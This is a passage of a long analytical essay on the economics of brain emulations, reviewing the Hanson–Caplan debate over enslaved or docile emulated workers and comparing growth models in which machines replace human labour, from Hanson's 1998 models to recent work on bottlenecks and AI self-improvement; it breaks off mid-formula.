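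Peter McCluskey, an investor who also reviewed the book, replied below Caplan's post that this works only if tasks are fairly uniform. Two copies of a lawyer will get different cases, and the copy that loses may have had the harder case. Speed also makes supervision harder. A human who checked once a day on workers running at a thousand times human speed would see them about once every three years of their time, which McCluskey compared to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Owners would need emulated overseers, and he expected them to sympathise with workers like themselves. Caplan could answer that owners would select overseers who lack sympathy, as he believes planters did.

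In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson objected that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This is a good argument about the first emulations, but one enslaved worker could later supply copies for every job that slaves do. Hanson accepts this, so his case depends mainly on whether slaves would be more productive.

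### What forced labour has achieved

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery by separating three rights, over a person's pain, actions and income. Under what he calls full control, an owner holds all three and uses pain to force specific actions, as on galleys and in cotton fields. Under mixed control, slaves decide many details of their work and keep some income, and a few eventually buy their freedom. Owners used this arrangement more for craftsmen, servants and others whose work required judgement or gave them chances for sabotage. Stefano Fenoaltea had explained a similar pattern in 1984, arguing that threats produce effort but frightened and resentful workers are careless, so owners offer rewards where care matters.

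Hanson expects most emulation jobs to be complex, which would make full control inefficient. He thinks owners could get the benefits of mixed control from free workers who owed them money. He also argues that low wages would leave little for a slave owner to take. But he predicts only that wages will fall to at most about four times the cost of running an emulation. In trades at the top of that range, an owner could keep three-quarters of what a free worker would earn, so the temptation to enslave workers would be large.

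Robin Hanson's review mistakenly put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South. *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, by the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), gives figures ranging from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hansen also knew of no historian who equates indentured servitude with slavery, as Hanson had seemed to. The population error matters more, because Hanson had used the rarity of slavery as evidence against Caplan. Southern planters sold cotton on a competitive world market for decades, which suggests that full control of workers can survive competition when output is easy to measure.

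Planters weighed each slave's cotton, often daily. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimated that the amount a slave picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, and attributed most of the increase to new varieties of cotton. Edward Baptist argued in 2014 that owners achieved the increase by whipping slaves who missed rising quotas, which is close to the system Caplan describes. Olmstead and Rhode seem to have the better evidence on what caused the increase, but planters certainly used the whip to enforce quotas.

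Caplan's main example for complex work is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution if they failed and produced a bomb quickly. The example is weaker than he suggests, because it shows that frightened people can do excellent science but not that fear improved their work. The programme took four years from its expansion in 1945, with help from spies who supplied an American design. American scientists, who could resign, had built the original in about three years, though with far more money and industry behind them. Stalin also gave successful scientists honours, cars and country houses, and many of them wanted their country to have the bomb.

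Hanson and Caplan agree that labour in Soviet and Nazi camps was usually unproductive. Caplan thinks this is because the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to maximise output. That fits many of them, but Leonid Borodkin and Simon Ertz found that managers at Norilsk, a Soviet camp that produced nickel, cared a good deal about output. Guards there could use as much force as they liked, but managers still found it useful to add pay, better food and shorter sentences to the threats.

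Caplan is right that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit, so it can't show how well terror works on people who can't leave. But he offers no study showing that terror raises output in creative jobs. The historical record fits Hanson's view for creative jobs but is much less reassuring about simple ones.

### Selecting for docility

If emulations were docile enough, owners would hardly need threats. Caplan (2016) says that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources frightening them, and notes that American owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". On his account, most emulations would work willingly, so the Soviet scientists are a poor model for them. The dispute then depends on whether the most profitable workers are docile.

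In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson replied that docility would be worth so much only if rebellion were frequent and costly, in which case free workers would be the better choice. He also found that psychologists group docility with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. He found no data on how docility affected the prices of American slaves, but the price data do show that buyers paid more for slaves sold with a guarantee against running away, so they valued at least one kind of obedience.

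Correlations among ordinary workers can't settle whether copied workers would be docile, because an owner needs only one suitable person to copy. If docility and talent were unrelated, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would be in the top thousandth for both. An owner who cared only about talent could instead copy someone in the top millionth. Choosing a docile worker would therefore mean accepting less talent, which would be worthwhile for a warehouse job but probably not for a chief engineer.

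Hanson and Caplan also disagree less than their language suggests. Hanson expects emulations to be agreeable, conscientious workaholics who work perhaps twelve hours a day, which is similar to Caplan's humble workaholics. They differ over whether such people would still quarrel, fall in love and have interests of their own. The most productive people alive generally do, which favours Hanson's view unless someone can remove those traits without making emulations less productive.

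### Altering copied minds

Alexander thinks engineers would manage that. They could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects. He worries most about employers controlling the reward centres of their workers' brains, which he considers worse than slavery because the workers would never want to do anything else. A reader commented on Overcoming Bias that experiments with voles already show chemicals can stop animals forming pair bonds, so firms might prevent workers from falling in love, or make them love the company.

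In *Social Science Critics*, Hanson argues that useful redesign of the brain would be slow because the brain is a large and complex legacy system that evolution did not make easy to understand or modify. Research on voles illustrates this difficulty. Drugs that block the hormone oxytocin had prevented pair bonding in voles, but in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that voles bred without the usual oxytocin receptor still formed bonds.

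He also answered, on Overcoming Bias, that apparent distractions are often useful. Breaks raise output even in well-motivated workers, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and friendships help people get things done. He cited Alexander himself, a psychiatrist who also writes long essays, as someone employers in an emulation economy would want largely unchanged. A small 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues offers some support. Healthy volunteers given stimulants before a puzzle about packing the most valuable items into a bag tried harder but chose less well.

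These answers make a complete redesign unlikely in the year or two that Hanson allows for the era. They are less convincing about small changes, and Hanson assumes about a thousand useful "tweaks". A firm could test settings on identical copies and keep whichever raised output, without understanding why it worked. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), by McCluskey, counts the assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand among the most uncertain in the book. If that assumption is wrong, even large changes might come quickly.

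### The five-page audit

Caplan first estimated that if he was right about docility, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. According to *Hanson's Predictions*, he then checked five random pages (189, 216, 241, 304 and 336) from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. Afterwards he lowered his estimate to 80%, though he admitted that he didn't know how to score the exercise.

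Hanson's count of 63% wrong, on Overcoming Bias, left out four of Caplan's 23 comments. He thought Caplan had misread two of those passages, disputed only a word in the third and declined to judge the fourth. The other 19 comments comprised 7 favourable judgements and 12 disagreements, which Hanson grouped by subject:

| Subject | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Emulations' personalities, identities and clans | 6 |
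| Product variety and humans' share of wealth | 2 |
| Cities | 2 |
| Sources of innovation | 1 |
| Computer security | 1 |

Hanson gets his lower figure of 31% by removing the dispute over robot-like emulations. He counts the first six passages as correct, which leaves 6 disagreements out of 19. Excluding those six passages would give 6 out of 13, or 46%.

Caplan's comments suggest that even more depends on docility. He rejected the forecast about product variety because he expected robot-like emulations and very rich humans, and the forecast about wealth because he expected emulations to own nothing. But he approved the forecast that humans would live as comfortable retirees only because he expected docile workers. Reversing all nine of these verdicts would leave 5 disagreements out of 19, or 26%, so this one premise accounts for most of the disagreement between the two men on these pages.

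The percentages are too uncertain to support strong conclusions about the whole book. Even if the 19 judgements were independent, they would be consistent with Caplan rejecting anywhere from about 40% to 80% of similar passages, and they plainly come in clusters. Hanson counted about 35 claims on the five pages, and Caplan chose which to quote. In three of his seven favourable verdicts, Caplan called the passage very vague but acceptable. He also accepted that the economy would grow much faster, but took this to mean a few extra percentage points a year, while Hanson meant a doubling every month.

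Both judges also had reputations at stake, and their marks measured agreement rather than accuracy. Hanson wanted to be judged against the consensus of academic research, but Caplan mostly used his own judgement. A better test would give several economists and psychologists a larger random sample and have each mark it twice, once assuming docile emulations and once assuming ordinary people.

### Forecasts that don't depend on personality

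One reader of Overcoming Bias expected economics to describe extraterrestrials, but did not expect them to pair off or enjoy leisure. A short reply, evidently Hanson's, said that much of economics is robust enough to describe people who chew coca, take amphetamines or have been castrated. That is true of the forecasts that rest on costs and competition, but many others rest on psychology:

| Forecast | Main basis | If minds are docile or altered |
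|---|---|---|
| The price of labour falls towards the cost of running a copy | Cheap copying and competition | Still holds, but owners receive the price |
| Firms train one worker and copy the result | Cost of training | Still holds |
| Fast minds that work together stay close together | Speed of light | Still holds |
| Many tasks last about an hour | Mental fatigue | Fails if engineers can remove fatigue |
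| Copies of one person trust each other and pool their money | Loyalty and a shared identity | Doubtful, and impossible if they own nothing |
| Romance, religion and loyalty to brands persist | Human desires | Mostly fails |

The forecast about cities depends only partly on the emulations' psychology. Communication delays and the cost of moving goods would draw fast workers' hardware together whatever their personalities, though cheap power and cooling might draw some of it to remote places. The pleasures of city life, such as a choice of friends, clubs and lovers, would attract only emulations who still wanted them.

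## Growth models in which machines replace human labour

Factories can make more machines, but not more people. In the standard growth model, each extra machine adds less than the one before if the number of workers stays the same, so investment alone cannot keep income per person rising, and long-run growth depends on better technology. Investors would escape this limit if they could buy workers as well as machines. Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* works out what would happen then. Its machine workers can be emulations or any other kind of AI, since only their cost and output matter.

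### Hanson's 1998 model

The model starts from a common production function,

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology and L is labour. M stands for ordinary computers, and K for all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Economists call it the input's share because, under competition, it is roughly the share of income that the input earns. Hanson's shares add up to less than 1, so doubling every input would less than double output, as one would expect if something else, such as land, were also scarce. He chose this deliberately, to keep growth steady and the results conservative.

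His change to the standard model is to write labour as

L = H + U

with H for human workers and U for machines that can do the same work. Ordinary computers complement human workers, while machine workers substitute for them.

Investors build machine workers only when these earn enough. A computer that costs P must earn interest on P, and must also make up for its own loss of value as newer computers get cheaper. If r is the interest rate and p the rate at which computer prices fall, investors build machine workers once

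wage ≥ (r + p)P

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of decline p of about 35% a year. If the interest rate r is 5%, a machine worker with a price P of $100,000 must bring in about $40,000 in its first year to be worth buying, compared with $5,000 if prices were constant. Fast progress therefore gives investors a reason to wait. But wages rise and P falls, so the wage eventually reaches (r + p)P, without anyone having to invent machine intelligence at that moment. Investors then add enough machine workers to keep the wage at (r + p)P, so it falls along with the price of computers.

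The growth rate follows from adding up the inputs. With a constant interest rate, general capital grows as fast as output. The stock of computers grows faster than output, by p, because firms buy more of them as they get cheaper. Let g be the growth rate of output, gA that of technology and n that of the human population. Before anyone builds machine workers,

g = (gA + αn + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Afterwards nearly all labour comes from machines, so labour grows at the same pace as the stock of computers, and

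g = (gA + (α + γ)p) ÷ (1 − β − α − γ)

Labour's share α now multiplies the fast fall in computer prices instead of slow population growth. The denominator, which reflects how strongly growth reinforces itself, is also smaller. Extra output pays for more capital and workers, which in turn produce more output.

Hanson's example uses shares of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for general capital and 0.02 for computers, with population growing at 1.5% a year and technology at 1%. The first equation gives

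(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3%

and the second gives

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45%

The economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. The machine workforce grows even faster, at about 80% a year, so output per worker falls if machines are counted as workers.

Hanson also considers jobs that customers want only humans to do. If these keep a share of 0.05, growth falls to about 31% and the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. Human wages would then rise with output.

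### What drives the result

The paper gives results for only one rate of decline in computer prices, but it is easy to put others into the equations. Only the first row of this table is Hanson's. The other two are new calculations that change nothing but p:

| Computer prices | Growth without machine workers | Growth with machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every two years | 4.3% | 45% |
| Halve every four years | 3.6% | 25% |
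| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

If computer prices stay constant, replacing human labour raises growth by only about half. About 41 of the 45 percentage points of growth therefore come from assuming that computers keep getting cheaper at their 1990s pace while doing nearly all the work. Machine labour lets the whole economy benefit from progress in computing, which previously affected an input with a share of only 2%.

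Hanson treats the fall in computer prices as exogenous, so a boom in his model cannot slow it by making chips scarce or speed it up by funding more chip research. He thinks this assumption understates the effect on growth, but it could also overstate it, because the model lets prices keep halving forever.

The figures also depend heavily on how strongly returns diminish. If all the shares are a fifth larger, and technology grows more slowly so that the starting growth rate stays the same, the new doubling time is under six months instead of 18.

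In another variation, technology and computer prices improve with experience. Hanson picks values that reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time without machine workers. If machines then take over jobs worth just 0.9 percentage points of output, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At a full percentage point, steady growth is no longer possible and the economy accelerates without limit. In the same equation, ordinary computers could cause this acceleration just by raising their own share from 2% to 3%. That makes the result hard to believe, and Hanson was sensible to rely on the less dramatic version.

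### Why wages rise and then fall

In the simplest version of the model, machines can suddenly do every job. A more realistic version ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers do the lowest-ranked jobs and humans do the rest, with the border moving up as computers get cheaper. Each job complements all the others, so a computer that takes one person's job makes everybody else's work more valuable.

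The human wage in this version is proportional to output per person multiplied by the fraction of jobs that humans still do. If that fraction falls from 90% to 80%, wages still rise as long as output per person grows by more than 12.5%, which a modern economy can manage in several years. If the fraction falls from 20% to 10%, output per person must double just to keep wages level. The same amount of automation is therefore harmless early on but very damaging once humans do few of the jobs. This explains why two centuries of machinery have mostly raised wages, and why Hanson doesn't find that history reassuring.

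In his example of how fast the change could be, humans' advantage over computers is three times as large at the job three-quarters of the way up the range as at the job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. The human wage depends on how humans compare with computers at the border between their jobs. Over the four years, a computer's earnings fall to a quarter of their old level and the human advantage at the border triples, so the human wage falls by a quarter, even though output per person more than doubles.

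Wages need not keep falling if the human advantage grows without limit towards the top of the range. Korinek and Suh (2024) make the same point more generally with a later model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by complexity and treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and investment, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it. Neither model determines which case is real, because that depends on brains and computers.

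### Tasks that hold back the rest

*The Age of Em* assumes much faster growth than the 1998 model, with the economy doubling every month. Hanson gives two arguments for this. One extrapolates from past jumps in growth, and the other uses a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if factories could make the other half as quickly, or in about five weeks if those parts took ten times as long.

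Caplan replied on Econlib that there are "literally hundreds of bottlenecks", from zoning laws to natural resources. Even the countries friendliest to new technology have plenty of regulations, and if emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. The printer illustrates his point, since the slow half of its parts accounts for almost all of the five weeks. If one essential part took a year to make, the printer could copy itself at most once a year, however quickly the other parts were made.

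Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the objection into a growth model. According to the summary in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else. The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it ever did. When productivity rises elsewhere, activities that haven't improved become relatively expensive and take up more of people's spending. Farming, by contrast, has become so productive that it accounts for only about 1% of American output, so further improvements in farming hardly affect growth.

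The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is below 1, tasks are strong complements, so unlimited amounts of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A farm with free and unlimited picking machines still sells only as much fruit as its drivers can carry to market. Hanson's production function sets σ to exactly 1, so human-only jobs lengthen his economy's doubling time from 18 months to 27, whereas with any lower σ they would eventually stop the boom.

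Suppose machines do all but a fraction f of tasks, in unlimited amounts, and people move to the tasks that are left. Rearranged in terms of σ, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula says that output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Part of the gain comes from the unlimited supply of automated work, and part from having more people on each remaining task. For several values of f and σ, the factors are:

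| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million | 400 | 89 |
| 10% | 1 million | 100 | 32 |
| 25% | 4,100 | 16 | 8 |

The left-hand column shows the result of taking "unlimited" literally in a formula, and is not a serious forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if machines could do only nine times as much of each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The right-hand column is more interesting because it shows large gains even under assumptions they consider pessimistic.

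These are one-off gains, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A hundredfold rise over 17 years means growth of about 30% a year, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for "explosive" growth. Over 80 years it means about 6%. Even the smallest gain in the table, a factor of eight, would have to be spread over about 70 years to add no more than three percentage points to annual growth. Caplan's forecast can therefore be right only if the transition is very slow or the bottlenecks are much worse than those in the table.

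Much worse bottlenecks are possible. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour. Those estimates probably overstate how well one task can replace another, because firms also respond to higher wages by giving tasks to machines. Nobody has good evidence on f either. Hundreds of bottlenecks need not be worse than a few, because their effect depends on how much essential work they cover and how long they last.

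Bottlenecks also affect the timing of growth. With σ at 0.5, automating the first 1% of tasks raises output by 2%. When only a tenth of tasks remain, automating another 1% of the original total raises output by 23%. If machines take over tasks at a constant pace, growth will be modest for decades and then become very fast, provided the last tasks can be automated. A slow start is therefore poor evidence against the forecast, which makes it hard to test.

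### Buying workers with output

Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, make two further arguments for explosive growth. The first adds research to the model. Ideas get harder to find, but a growing machine workforce could search for more of them. They use an estimate of US research productivity to calculate that growth will accelerate if the inputs that investment can increase have a combined share above 0.68. Capital, computers and machine workers have a combined share of 0.77 in Hanson's example, so his economy would accelerate if its output also paid for research at the estimated productivity.

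Their second argument needs no new ideas at all. If people save a fraction s of output and invest it in machines and machine workers, growth exceeds 30% a year as long as a machine worker costs less than about

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At 2023 hardware prices, a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, one estimate for the human brain, cost about $15,000. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, and many countries save that much. But this result depends almost entirely on the estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, people would have to save everything they produced. The argument is much weaker for a copied brain than for an efficient AI, because the 10¹⁹ operations a second that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for an emulation would require hardware 10,000 times cheaper than in 2023. If prices halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, that fall would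 take about 33 years.

When a reader of Econlib asked what Hanson's emulations would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, in this case computers, energy, cooling and so on. In such an economy, output could double many times while the goods that humans consume increased far less. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that raising consumption per human is harder than multiplying workers, but reply that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would multiply its output many times without any new technology.

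They also reply to nine objections, and two of the replies bear on Caplan's examples. On natural resources, they calculate that land use could grow about a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold before reaching the planet's limits. Even a hundredfold increase would allow nearly two decades of explosive growth. They get these figures by comparing today's built-up area with all habitable land, and today's energy use with sunlight. The land estimate is generous, since farms, forests and homes already occupy much of that land.

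On regulation, they point out that Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, and gave up in the 1840s after decades of smuggling. But data centres are harder to hide than blueprints. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The same paper estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so Caplan was right about the obstacle, but it has not yet stopped the expansion.

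Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They base this estimate on judgement rather than a calculation in the paper. The models support their narrower claim that a very low probability would be hard to justify.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar growth rate with a simpler argument. They show that investment alone can sustain growth if machines substitute for people easily enough, which requires σ above 1. Once machines do every essential task, output could grow as fast as computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30% a year. They assume that energy and other hardware never run short, so their model doesn't address most of Caplan's objection.

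### When computing power sets the value of work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, deals with bottlenecks differently. He separates work that growth cannot do without, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or live performance, whose supply can stay fixed while the economy grows. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

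From these two premises it follows that machines eventually do some of every essential task. If people alone did one of them, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its value would rise until it was worth spending computing power on. In the simplest case, where all work is essential, output becomes

Y = A(Q + human labour measured in computing power)

where Q is the stock of computing power and A is now the output that one unit of it produces. Before, people and computers multiplied each other's contributions. Here they merely add up, and output in the long run grows as fast as Q.

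As in the example of the copied lawyers, the cost of doing the same work by computer limits human wages, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo supports this with estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all of today's computers and perhaps 10⁵⁴ in the distant future. By these estimates, the process seems to have hardly begun. At 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second per brain, eight billion people have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of today's computers. If the computers' total doubled every seven months, roughly the recent pace for AI chips, it would match the human total in about 8 to 13 years.

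In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much in total. Some workers would still lose, particularly those whose last unautomated task suddenly became cheap to automate.

In Hanson's model, by contrast, human wages halve every two years. The difference comes from the models' assumptions about the supply of machines. Restrepo takes the amount of computing power as given, and each unit keeps a constant value in terms of output, so a worker earns a constant amount for the computing power their work saves. In Hanson's model, investors can buy as many machine workers as they like at an ever lower price, so the amount a human worker saves them keeps falling. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument for the zone without AI also fails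 if workers there must outbid machines for another scarce resource, such as land. Hanson's model seems the safer guide to wages, since people need somewhere to live and factories can mass-produce computers.

Restrepo's premise that computers can do every task is also open to doubt. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes instead that there is at least one essential physical task machines can never do, however much computing power they use, so human labour persists. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is the cost of having humans verify what machines have done. Verification limits how far firms can rely on AI today, but it would remain a bottleneck only if machines never learned to check each other's work reliably.

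Restrepo extends the model to science, where machines can do the research as well. Output then grows faster than computing power but still doesn't explode. This result depends on his decision to fix the growth rate of computing power in advance. If a richer economy bought computers faster, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth could accelerate.

### Machines that improve machines

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, study one source of faster progress directly. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI. This loop sustains an acceleration by itself only if

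return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If their product is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and the acceleration fades unless people, chips or data keep increasing.

They set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To measure AI ability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, and they estimate the third term at 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes research at least about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

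The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The figure is rough because the engineers were rating a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. On the other hand, 9% is an average over the period, and the gain per point seems to be increasing.

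At 9% the product is a little under 0.6. A loop of that strength would still more than double the effect of any improvement from outside it, just as reinvestment magnifies growth in Hanson's equation. Two of the nine called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Bottlenecks could weaken the loop here too. Researchers need computers to test new ideas, so an AI that proposes a hundred times as many ideas may leave more of them waiting to be tested. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. Some new algorithms may also help only when developers have more computing power for training. Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computers in this work, but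 the results are inconclusive.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not raise economic growth much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. Machines could become extremely good at improving algorithms, because a computer can check the result at once, but progress slowly at work that is harder to judge. A 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives is consistent with this so far. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

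Executives may not be good forecasters, and firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology. If the bottleneck models are right, early effects would also be small. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, which could settle part of the question.

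## Extrapolating from past changes in the growth rate

*The Age of Em* also has an argument for monthly doubling that doesn't involve technology. Growth has sped up enormously before, so if it speeds up again by a similar factor, the economy will double in weeks. The argument comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which is based on estimates of world output over two million years.

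### Where the figures come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson relied mainly on a series from the economic historian Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). For the years since 1820, De Long used Angus Maddison's reconstructions of income per person. For earlier dates he had only population estimates. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed, as Malthus might have, that the same relation held in earlier times. This let him infer income per person from population growth rates, then multiply it by population to get output. He also added a fourfold rise in income since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods, an adjustment he called somewhat arbitrary.

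De Long's output figures before 1820 are therefore population estimates converted into output. The economic historian Gregory Clark, reviewing one of Maddison's books in 2009, called all of Maddison's estimates for those years fictions and compared them to medieval relics. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that De Long's method makes income rise by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated a slight fall.

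The population figures are not much more reliable. De Long warned that the agreement among most authorities doesn't make them correct, and Roodman notes that they have largely copied and adjusted earlier figures. Timothy Guinnane argued in 2023 that the atlas behind many of these figures contains numbers that are little more than guesses. Its compilers sometimes inferred a region's population from what they believed about its economy, which makes the numbers poor evidence about economic growth.

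For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's population figures with two others, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman found an apparent error in the source of the second figure, because the source's assumptions about land area and density imply nearly ten million people. De Long's table has only four million in 10,000 BC, so the corrected figure would leave no growth between 750,000 and 10,000 BC. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

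### Three modes and two speed-ups

Hanson treated history as a sequence of growth modes, long eras in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. In his account, a faster way of growing starts in a small part of the economy and eventually sets the pace for the whole. To combine an old mode producing x with a new one producing y, he used the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two simply add up. A higher a makes the change sharper, as when farmers and hunters compete for the same land, and a lower a makes it more gradual, as when farming and industry help each other. His preferred fit gives an a of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, with these modes:

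| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 |

The last row's doubling time of 6.3 years looks odd because world output has never grown that fast for long. Hanson attributes this to a transition to industry so gradual that it was still only about halfway complete in 2000, when output was doubling roughly every 15 years.

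Farming growth was 224,000 ÷ 909, or about 246, times as fast as hunting growth, and industrial growth was 909 ÷ 6.3, or about 144, times as fast as farming growth. If the next mode is faster than industry by either ratio, its doubling time will be 6.3 years divided by 246 or 144, which is 9 or 16 days. Using the observed 15 years instead changes the answer a good deal:

| Industry's doubling time | 6.3 years | 15 years |
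|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from hunting to farming | 246 | 246 |
| Speed-up from farming to industry | 144 | 61 |
| Next doubling time | 9 or 16 days | 22 or 90 days |

The longer of the two results is more than five times its previous value, because a slower industrial mode increases the starting figure and reduces the speed-up it is divided by.

Hanson also illustrated how sudden the change might be. If a growth mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks first had a noticeable effect in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

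### The projection for 2025

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson reported a much milder forecast from the same research. The median projection was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which means growing by 41 to 100% a year. The world economy grew by a little over 3% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2026 were also close to 3%. At that pace, output doubles about every 22 years.

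The miss counts against the forecast, but not decisively. A median date leaves half the probability for later years, and Hanson said the uncertainties were large. He also thought his method was worse at predicting timing than growth rates. When he fitted his preferred model only to data up to 1900, it gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but predicted that industry would become dominant in about 2060 instead of 2020.

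Growth within the industrial mode fits Hanson's model less well. His preferred fit implies that world growth should have risen from about 5% a year in 2000 to nearly 6% in 2025. Actual growth in 2025 was only about 4%, even after adding about 0.7 percentage points for De Long's allowance for new goods, which Hanson's data include. The long transition to a 6.3-year doubling time that the fit predicts doesn't seem to be happening.

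The milder forecast probably came from a different fit to the same history. Announcing his results by email in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next one at between a month and four years. Those figures match a version of the model that adds four growth modes together, including an extra one between farming and industry that began in 1730 and doubled every 58 years. In this version, growth sped up by factors of about 267, 15 and 4 between successive modes. Repeating one of these speed-ups would give a next doubling time of three weeks, one year or four years, respectively. The one-year result fits the projection for 2025.

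In the fit that Hanson came to prefer, the extra mode becomes part of a slow transition. This leaves only the very large speed-ups, so the forecast shrinks from years to weeks. The abstract of a later version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), gives the forecast in days. *The Age of Em*, as quoted on Econlib, gives a range of one week to one month, and Hanson uses one month for the rest of the book. The difference between four years and nine days comes mostly from how a statistician describes the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, not from new evidence about the future.

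The four-mode version also did better in Hanson's own test. When fitted to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output in the data grew 37-fold.

### Smooth acceleration

Other economists see no separate modes in the record. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed a single process that had been speeding up all along. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people. He started from the fact that an idea is just as useful to a million people as to a thousand, so a larger population should make faster progress. The simplest version is

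growth rate = s × (size)ᴮ

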